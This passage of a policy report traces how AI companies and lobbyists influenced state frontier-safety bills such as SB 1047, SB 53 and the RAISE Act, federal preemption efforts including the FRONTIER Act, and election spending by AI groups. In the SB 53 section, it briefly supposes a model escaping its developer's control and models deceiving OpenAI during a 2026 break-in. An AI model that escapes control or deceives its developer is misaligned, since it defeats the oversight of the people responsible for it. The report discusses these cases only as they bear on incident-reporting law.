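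The letter may have helped, but the EU also had a practical reason to delay, since the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready. One of Wei's European interviewees had suggested in 2024 that some companies could be deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. If so, the companies helped create the reason for the delay they later requested. This is only one person's suggestion, and the standards committees' minutes and drafts would be better evidence than more interviews.

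## What happened to state AI safety bills

In US states, outsiders can often trace a company's request from its letter to the finished law. Companies write to named legislators, committees publish analyses of each bill, and a governor who vetoes one explains why. California is the best example because state senator Scott Wiener wrote two frontier safety bills there a year apart. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

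### SB 1047 and the letters about it

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An early version would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' annual certifications, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers would have had to set up safety procedures before training a model that cost at least $100 million, then assess the model's risks, with checks by outside auditors, before using or releasing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adds that companies renting out large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were and be able to cut off their access.

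Meta complained that developers would have to meet standards nobody had written yet. Its letter to Wiener also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't switch off other people's copies, so a shutdown rule was harder on Meta than on companies that keep their models on their own servers. Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, Local News Matters reports, and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter claiming the bill could "kill California tech". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would discourage investment. But The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) points out that Meta, Microsoft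 and Google wrote little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, which would have been awkward to attack in public.

Anthropic did object to the whistleblower clauses, along with much else in the bill. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 only with substantial changes. Above all, it wanted to stop the state from enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. Under its alternative, a developer would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but could decide what the plan contained. If a weakness in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had misused the model.

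Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so rules written in 2024 might lock in bad ones. It also argued that an AI developer has more responsibility for misuse than the maker of a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack, because the developer can train its model to refuse, while the laptop maker can't prevent the misuse.

Anthropic has since changed its position. In 2026 it asked Congress to give the government the power to block releases, the kind of early enforcement it had wanted California to give up. The company had partly allowed for this change in August 2024, when it wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

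Legislators amended the bill on 15 August. The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges. They also narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a company from releasing an unsafe model. Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that the industry had won significant concessions.

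Six days later, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. Legislators had kept the checks on cloud customers, the broad whistleblower protections and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it wasn't certain, and didn't ask Newsom to sign.

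This is unusually good evidence that a company changed a bill. Anthropic's requests were specific, the amendments followed within weeks, and Wiener, the bill's sponsor, linked the two himself. But he had a reason to advertise the connection, since he wanted to show that he had listened to the industry. Other critics were asking for changes at the same time, including Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which wrote to him on 8 August on behalf of open-source developers. The amendments didn't satisfy all the critics, and Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) urged Newsom to pursue alternatives.

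OpenAI opposed the whole bill. OpenAI (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, copied to Newsom, that the federal government should handle risks such as biological weapons, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. The letter proposed no amendments. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly unfair, because the letter objected to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks, but Wiener could not have satisfied OpenAI's objections without dropping the bill. OpenAI may have asked for specific changes earlier, since it thanked his staff for several months of discussions.

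### Why Newsom vetoed it

The Assembly passed Senator Scott Wiener's AI bill 49 to 15, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes, so the bill depended on Governor Newsom.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which he thought might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected to its strict standards for large models even when people used them for basic tasks. But he rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating national security risks, and he thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress didn't act. OpenAI got the veto it wanted, but apparently not because its letter persuaded him.

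Newsom's stated reasons don't fully explain the veto either. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. If a size threshold creates false security, SB 53 has the same fault. SB 53 differed mainly in requiring much less of developers, so the cost to the industry probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests. He did note in the message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

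OpenAI was one of many warning Newsom about that cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto, arguing that the bill would deter small businesses from using open-source AI. Leading Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter telling the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained after the amendments. Newsom might well have listened to prominent members of his own party without any letter from OpenAI. Companies may have influenced those members too, but the letters can't show whether they did.

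Senator Scott Wiener had little chance to negotiate with Governor Newsom. After the veto, Wiener's office (2024) said it would have welcomed Newsom's input while there was still time to change the bill.

### SB 53 and the governor's experts

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose startup had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). In its June 2025 report, the group nevertheless recommended that developers disclose their risk assessments and report serious incidents, and it called for stronger whistleblower protections. It cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking, as a reason to make companies share what they know about their products.

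The report endorsed no bill, but it gave Wiener recommendations that the governor himself had commissioned, which made a second veto harder to justify. In their argument to legislators, supporters of SB 53 matched each recommendation to a clause of the bill (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025).

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025, but that vote says little about the final law. It came before the expert report, when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Wiener added the safety disclosures afterwards, and the Assembly then cut them back. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the September cuts and says their purpose was to address opponents' concerns. Among other things, the amendments:

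- dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million
- reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers
- made risk assessments of models used inside the company confidential

The committee doesn't say which opponent asked for which cut. Most of the listed opponents were trade associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Senate's list of opponents includes eight business groups and no frontier developer, so outsiders can't tell which companies wanted the audits removed.

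In August 2025, OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law goes part of the way, letting the state accept federal rules or guidance in place of its own requirements if they are at least as strict.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that Anthropic also asked for more detailed testing requirements, which the law doesn't contain.

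The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Required before training, along with the ability to shut the model down | Published by the company, which decides what it contains |
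| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training; 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud customers | Checks on those who might train a large model | No checks |
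| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator; the state's emergency office receives reports |

The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, but SB 1047 would have held developers to a safety standard, while SB 53 makes them disclose and follow their own. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, SB 1047's penalties could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. They would have applied mostly when a model caused serious harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's penalties are smaller, but they also apply when a company fails to publish its plan.

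SB 53 resembles half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Developers write their own plans, and the state mainly checks that they publish them, follow them and tell the truth. The law also meets several requests that legislators had refused in 2024, including setting a 15-day deadline, dropping checks on cloud customers and excluding contractors from whistleblower protections. But it leaves out the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, and in this respect it is weaker than what Anthropic asked for.

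The clauses that match Anthropic's letter may not have come from it. The EU's AI Act also generally gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents, and the Assembly committee says the bill drew on that law. Trade associations had their own reasons to want fewer duties.

One of the September cuts looks damaging after the events of 2026. It limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so a model that escapes its developer's control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't have qualified under that clause. It might still have been reportable if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe.

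### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark said the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Industry groups also wanted to avoid a separate set of rules in every state.

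A New York governor can agree to sign a passed bill if legislators promise to amend it the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025. The agreed changes replaced much of the text with language modelled on California's SB 53, removed the ban on unsafe releases and reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, so its law is still somewhat stronger than California's.

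The smaller fines fit Clark's complaint, and the shared wording fits the industry's demand for consistency. But Hochul had a practical reason to copy a law that another large state had just adopted, and days before she signed, President Trump had ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. A super PAC was already campaigning against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, which may have worried other legislators. Whatever Hochul's reasons, opponents of SB 53 probably gained more than they had asked for, since the limits they won in California became the starting point in New York.

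### Audits in Illinois and California

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires annual audits, a requirement California had dropped. OpenAI endorsed the bill after it stopped supporting a liability shield. Its endorsement may have made it easier for legislators to vote for the audits, or the bill may already have been likely to pass.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on independent AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to approve organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and to publish its criteria by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess. These laws mainly regulate auditors, whereas the clause removed from SB 53 would have required developers to hire an auditor.

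Companies and trade groups disagreed about this kind of regulation too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded opposition to AB 1405 from industry associations, including TechCA, while OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53. The Hugging Face break-in, two months before Newsom signed, may have weakened the associations' case.

### Colorado, Utah and Connecticut

Colorado's 2024 AI Act mainly required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No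 President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The lawsuits probably added pressure, but they can't be the whole explanation. Polis had asked legislators to improve the act when he signed it in 2024, and they had already postponed its start to the end of June 2026. They needed to act that spring to change it before companies had to comply.

Utah's HB 286 would have resembled SB 53. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds, required large developers to publish safety plans and gave them 15 days to report incidents. Broadband Breakfast reports that it went further than SB 53 by letting whistleblowers sue and requiring child protection plans for popular chatbots. In a letter of 12 February 2026, the White House called the bill "unfixable" rather than asking for either addition to be removed, which left the sponsor, Doug Fiefia, with nothing to negotiate.

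A White House letter is also more threatening than one from a company. In December 2025, Trump had barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, so Utah risked losing funds if its senators passed the bill. But Republican voters didn't punish Fiefia for the bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

Connecticut's SB 5 became law even though CCIA asked Governor Lamont to veto it, warning that it would fragment regulation, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lamont had resisted broader AI bills in 2024 and 2025, and both died. By 2026, legislators knew his objections and could write a bill he would accept, so CCIA may have been asking him to veto a bill that already met them.

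### Requests and results

In the table, "granted" means only that the result matched the request. It doesn't mean that the request caused the result.

| Bill | Who asked | Request | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Little enforcement before harm occurs | Letter to committee chair | Partly granted |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | No Frontier Model Division | Letter to committee chair | Granted, though the bill then created a new board |
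| SB 1047 | Anthropic | 15 days to report incidents; no checks on cloud customers | Letter to committee chair | Refused in 2024, granted in SB 53 |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI | Leave frontier rules to the federal government | Letter to sponsor, copied to governor | Bill vetoed, but governor rejected the argument |
| SB 1047 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Veto | Letter to governor | Granted |
| SB 53 | Trade associations | Narrower duties, or no bill | Opposition in the legislature | Many duties cut; bill signed |
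| SB 53 | OpenAI | Count EU or federal commitments as compliance | Letter to governor | Partly granted |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | More detailed testing rules | Public statement | Refused |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic's co-founder | A narrower bill, with less risk to smaller companies | Public statement | Partly granted |
| SB 315 | OpenAI | Stronger Illinois rules | Endorsement | Bill passed |
| AB 1405 | TechCA and other associations | No bill | Opposition in committee | Refused |
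| Colorado AI Act | xAI and the Justice Department | Stop the act | Lawsuits | Legislature replaced it first |
| HB 286 | White House | No bill | Letter to Senate leader | Granted |
| SB 5 | CCIA | Veto | Testimony, then letter to governor | Refused |

These cases don't support the claim, sometimes made by people who advise companies on lobbying, that asking for amendments generally works better than opposing a whole bill. SB 1047 and HB 286, which powerful opponents wanted to defeat, failed, but SB 53, SB 5 and AB 1405 became law despite opposition. Anthropic's amendments changed SB 1047 but didn't save it, and OpenAI got the veto it wanted without proposing any.

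The two strategies also have different aims, so it makes little sense to rank them by a single measure. A company that wants no law may reasonably oppose the bill, while one that expects some law to pass has more to gain by shaping it. The strategies can help each other. Wiener had more reason to accept Anthropic's requests because OpenAI, Meta and others wanted to defeat his bill, and he might have conceded less without serious opponents. One advantage of amendments in this record is that they can outlast the bill. Several requests that Anthropic was refused appeared a year later in a law it hadn't written, though its requests may not be the reason.

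Governors mattered more than any other single official in California and New York. Newsom stopped one bill and commissioned the report that shaped the next, and Hochul rewrote a bill that had already passed. Persuading one governor is also simpler than persuading a majority of California's 120 legislators. But these cases are famous partly because the bills reached a governor. Most state AI bills die earlier, as HB 286 did, and most chances to change a bill's text also come earlier. Trade associations, for example, won their cuts to SB 53 in the Assembly. Governors can still influence these earlier stages because legislators try to avoid a veto, as they probably did in Connecticut.

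Critics also suspect that laws with company backing are weaker. The two California bills fit this pattern, since Anthropic fully endorsed only the weaker one. But the veto of the earlier bill and the trade associations' objections had already weakened SB 53 before Anthropic endorsed it, so the endorsement seems more like a response to the weakening than its cause. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law, which helps explain why a company that already followed them could support it without changing much. Such a law still matters for companies that haven't adopted those practices or might later drop them.

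The main exception is Illinois, where OpenAI endorsed a law that requires the annual audits California had dropped. Company backing therefore isn't a reliable sign of a weak law. A better test is whether the law requires anything the companies backing it weren't already doing, and whether they asked for cuts before endorsing it.

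## What happened to the campaign to override state AI laws

Congress can override state laws on frontier safety. Much of the AI industry has wanted it to do so since 2025, and President Trump has supported that goal throughout. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed an override. The first attempts offered defenders of state laws nothing in return. Later ones included federal safety rules, and the latest version would let stricter state laws stand.

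### Two defeats in Congress

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws by putting a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into Trump's 2025 budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort and argued that state regulation would slow the market's growth (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). OpenAI and Google had asked the administration that March for relief from state laws, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban.

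State attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators, who called the ban "reckless", also opposed it. Some Republicans joined them, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* notes. The most important was Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to keep state laws that protect children online and stop AI imitations of musicians. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for such laws. About a day later, she abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

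The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so a five-year ban might have passed if Blackburn had kept to the deal. The broad coalition made it easier for a Republican to break with her party's leaders, but the vote doesn't show which coalition members mattered most.

In November 2025, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress passes one every year. Trump urged them to "put it in the NDAA" or pass a separate law. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal a "poison pill", meaning a clause that could stop the whole bill from passing. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's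 Center for Civil Rights and Technology said that the proposal had nothing to do with defence and reflected the tech industry's priorities and lobbying money. He also pointed out that neither the Senate majority leader nor the House speaker had done much to promote it.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed, but doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that a defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Reaching 60 required Democratic votes, and the proposal gave Democrats no reason to support it.

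### What the president could do alone

The administration was drafting an executive order while House leaders were still working on the defence bill. Trump signed it on 11 December 2025 as Executive Order 14365. It required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose broadband funding, except the money for building networks.

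On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework itself changed no state law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, praised its urgency and warned that overly restrictive rules "may invite legal challenge". EPIC, a privacy group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

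On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Under this doctrine, a federal law can displace a state law without mentioning it, for example when a company can't obey both. The commission would still have to persuade courts that such a conflict exists. Colorado had already replaced its act when the commission voted.

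Executive action succeeded where legislation failed mainly because it needed so few people to agree. Trump needed only his own signature for the order, and the commission needed two votes to publish its proposal. But none of these documents can repeal a state law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding them will take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

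Executive action can put pressure on states even without a statute. The White House letter probably helped stop Utah's HB 286, and the Justice Department's lawsuit gave Colorado another reason to rewrite its act. But New York, Connecticut and California all enacted AI laws after Trump signed the order.

Companies also can't rely on the order as they could on a statute. A developer that stopped publishing its safety plan because it expected the Justice Department to defeat SB 53 would risk fines if the law survived. A later president could also withdraw the order and disband the task force. The order is therefore more useful for discouraging new state laws than for giving companies the single set of rules they say they want.

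### A three-year freeze in exchange for safety rules

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. Bullock writes that Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, and that their statements changed remarkably after the announcement. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

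Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits twice a year. Developers that broke the safety rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI.

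Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. The office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the new federal standards. Roll Call points out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and overriding it.

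Two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, criticised the override, as did the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Obernolte's former co-chair Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

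Safety groups also objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety laws, had begun advertising in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the current minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

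On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. The signers included Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's HB 286. They warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reports.

The draft's wording gives some support to that warning, because the line between developing a model and using it isn't always clear. Suppose a state bars companies from offering chatbots that give medical advice without a disclaimer. The state would call this a rule about use, but a developer could argue that the law regulates development because the only way to comply is to retrain the model. Even if the developer eventually lost, a court might suspend the law for much of the three years while it decided the case.

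The draft was also impractical as a single bill because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it up. Eleven bills on subjects such as research and education cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

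### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. They had narrowed the override during seven weeks of feedback, according to a press release from Trahan's office copied on Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, which had criticised the override in June, now supported the bill. The critics evidently had some influence, although the sponsors also needed a bill that more Democrats could vote for.

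The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

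Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A provisional order would generally last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding.

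Section 9(b) is the override. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- telling the public or the government how they test for and manage catastrophic risks
- submitting to outside audits or evaluations related to those risks
- reporting safety incidents to government

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases of AI, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

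This override covers fewer subjects than the June draft's, but it has no expiry date. A court might take the word "new" to mean only obligations that states add after the act passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. The sponsors clearly intended to override SB 53, since their summary lists it as a target.

Large developers would also have up to a year after the bill became law to publish their frameworks, but Section 9 does not delay the override of state laws. Companies could therefore spend months with neither the state nor the federal duty in force. One of the bill's supporters asked the sponsors to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready, according to another Trahan release on Capitol Releases.

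The incident-reporting part also appears to block more state rules than the bill replaces. It covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal reporting duty applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If more efficient methods let a company train a dangerous model with half that much computation, the company would have no federal duty to report an incident, and states couldn't impose one. Officials couldn't fix this by regulation, because the bill lets them raise the threshold but not lower it.

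Safety groups were more positive than they had been in June. ARI gave its view in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). On 28 July, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, and CCIA wasn't among them.

### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would turn Section 9(b) into floor preemption, leaving stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November.

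A federal floor requires a way to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective, which won't always be obvious. Suppose the federal law gives companies 15 days to report any serious incident, while a state gives them 5 days but covers only incidents that injure someone. The state's deadline is stricter, but its law covers fewer incidents. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the two laws clause by clause or as a whole.

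The effect of each proposal is easier to see with an example. Suppose a state passes an invented law, the Safe Models Act, with five requirements:

1. Frontier developers must commission an outside audit before every major release, and at least once a year.
2. They must publish a one-page summary of their safety work every year, which is less than the FRONTIER Act would require.
3. They may not punish employees who report dangers.
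4. Employers must tell job applicants when AI has scored their applications.
5. Companies must offer parental controls on chatbots.

| Proposal | Audits | Summary | Employee protection | Notice to applicants | Parental controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Blocked | Blocked | Probably blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Executive order, White House framework and FTC statement | Stand | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stand |
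| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Blocked for three years | Probably blocked for three years | Stands | Stand |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocked | Blocked | Probably stands | Stands | Stand |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Stand | Blocked | Probably stands | Stands | Stand |

The executive actions leave the whole act in place unless a court rules otherwise, but the state might face a lawsuit or lose broadband money. The table omits the defence bill proposal because House leaders hadn't released its wording when Quinlan wrote about it. Employee protection isn't one of the three areas in Section 9, so it probably fares better under the FRONTIER Act than under the June draft.

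### The case for one national rulebook

The industry's main argument is that companies can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December 2026, Schruers gave the example of states that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently, so that a company might not know which laws apply to it. A large company can hire lawyers to work this out, but a small one might withdraw from a state where compliance is too difficult. Schruers said that what matters is "a harmonized national approach" and that overriding state laws isn't an end in itself.

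These concerns are reasonable for state technology laws in general, but they apply less well to frontier safety laws. The age-check rules in Schruers's example protect minors, so many of them would remain in force under the FRONTIER Act. Small firms are already exempt from SB 53's heavier duties. Most differences between the laws also don't create conflicts. For example, a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting an incident will usually have met California's longer one too.

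The argument is stronger for audits. If ten states each required a separate audit of the same model, a developer's engineers would answer similar questions ten times, quite possibly without making the model any safer. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, so a national rule makes sense in principle. Fiefia agreed at the panel that the federal government should deal with such risks and that states should keep their authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

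In November 2025, the month of the defence bill attempt, CCIA published its estimate that an override would save the federal government $600 billion. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, expects that revenue because businesses would adopt AI faster.

The estimate holds only if state laws slow the adoption of AI, an override speeds it up, and faster adoption makes the economy more productive and raises taxable income. Federal taxes amount to roughly 17 percent of US output, so $561 billion in revenue would require about $3.3 trillion of extra output. That is a little under 1 percent of what the country is likely to produce over the decade, which is a lot to expect from removing state rules. If state laws slow adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, the total falls to about $320 billion. If they don't slow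 it at all, the total is only about $39 billion.

The figure also refers to state AI laws in general, and the FRONTIER Act overrides only a small part of them, so the figure can't show what that bill would save. An estimate of federal savings also leaves out what residents might lose, such as protection from fraud or discrimination.

State lawmakers reply that they are acting because Congress hasn't. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. The federal proposals support this argument. Hendrix, citing lawyers at DLA Piper, notes that the June draft's rules for frontier developers seem to draw on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the ten-year ban had passed in 2025, Congress might not have had those state laws to draw on.

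Fiefia also said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress did not update its own rules in that time, states could not respond to an unforeseen danger. Butler argued that Congress could still create a common standard by matching the strongest state protections. Companies would then have little reason to object to stricter state laws, and courts could settle any direct conflicts case by case.

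A federal floor would give the industry much less than it asked for, because California or New York could keep adding requirements. It would override only weaker state laws, which companies probably mind least. Companies might still accept a floor if it were strict enough that few states wanted to go further.

### Why Congress may not settle it soon

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December House vote on a package that included it. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill for a House that Democrats would soon control. Even with their new majority, Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump could veto a law that leaves stricter state rules in place. None of the three speakers at the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

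The difficulty of passing anything through Congress helped opponents of an override in 2025. It now hinders safety groups that want binding federal minimum standards that states could exceed. If Congress does nothing, the frontier AI laws in California and New York stay in force and other states can copy them, but most states still have no such law.

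## What election spending by AI groups achieved

The industry and its critics also tried to change who sits in Congress. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It is hard to tell which of their winning candidates would have lost without the money.

### Who paid

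Leading the Future has raised about $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The Los Angeles Times links $100 million of this to Andreessen Horowitz and the other $25 million to Greg Brockman and his wife. The group spends through two other super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats, so that it has allies whichever party controls Congress. A newer committee, Building the Future, is closely linked to the network.

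In a May 2026 complaint, Campaign Legal Center (2026) accused American Mission and Think Big of hiding whom they pay by sending nearly all their money through shell companies. The complaint is about where the money went, so it doesn't cast doubt on the totals.

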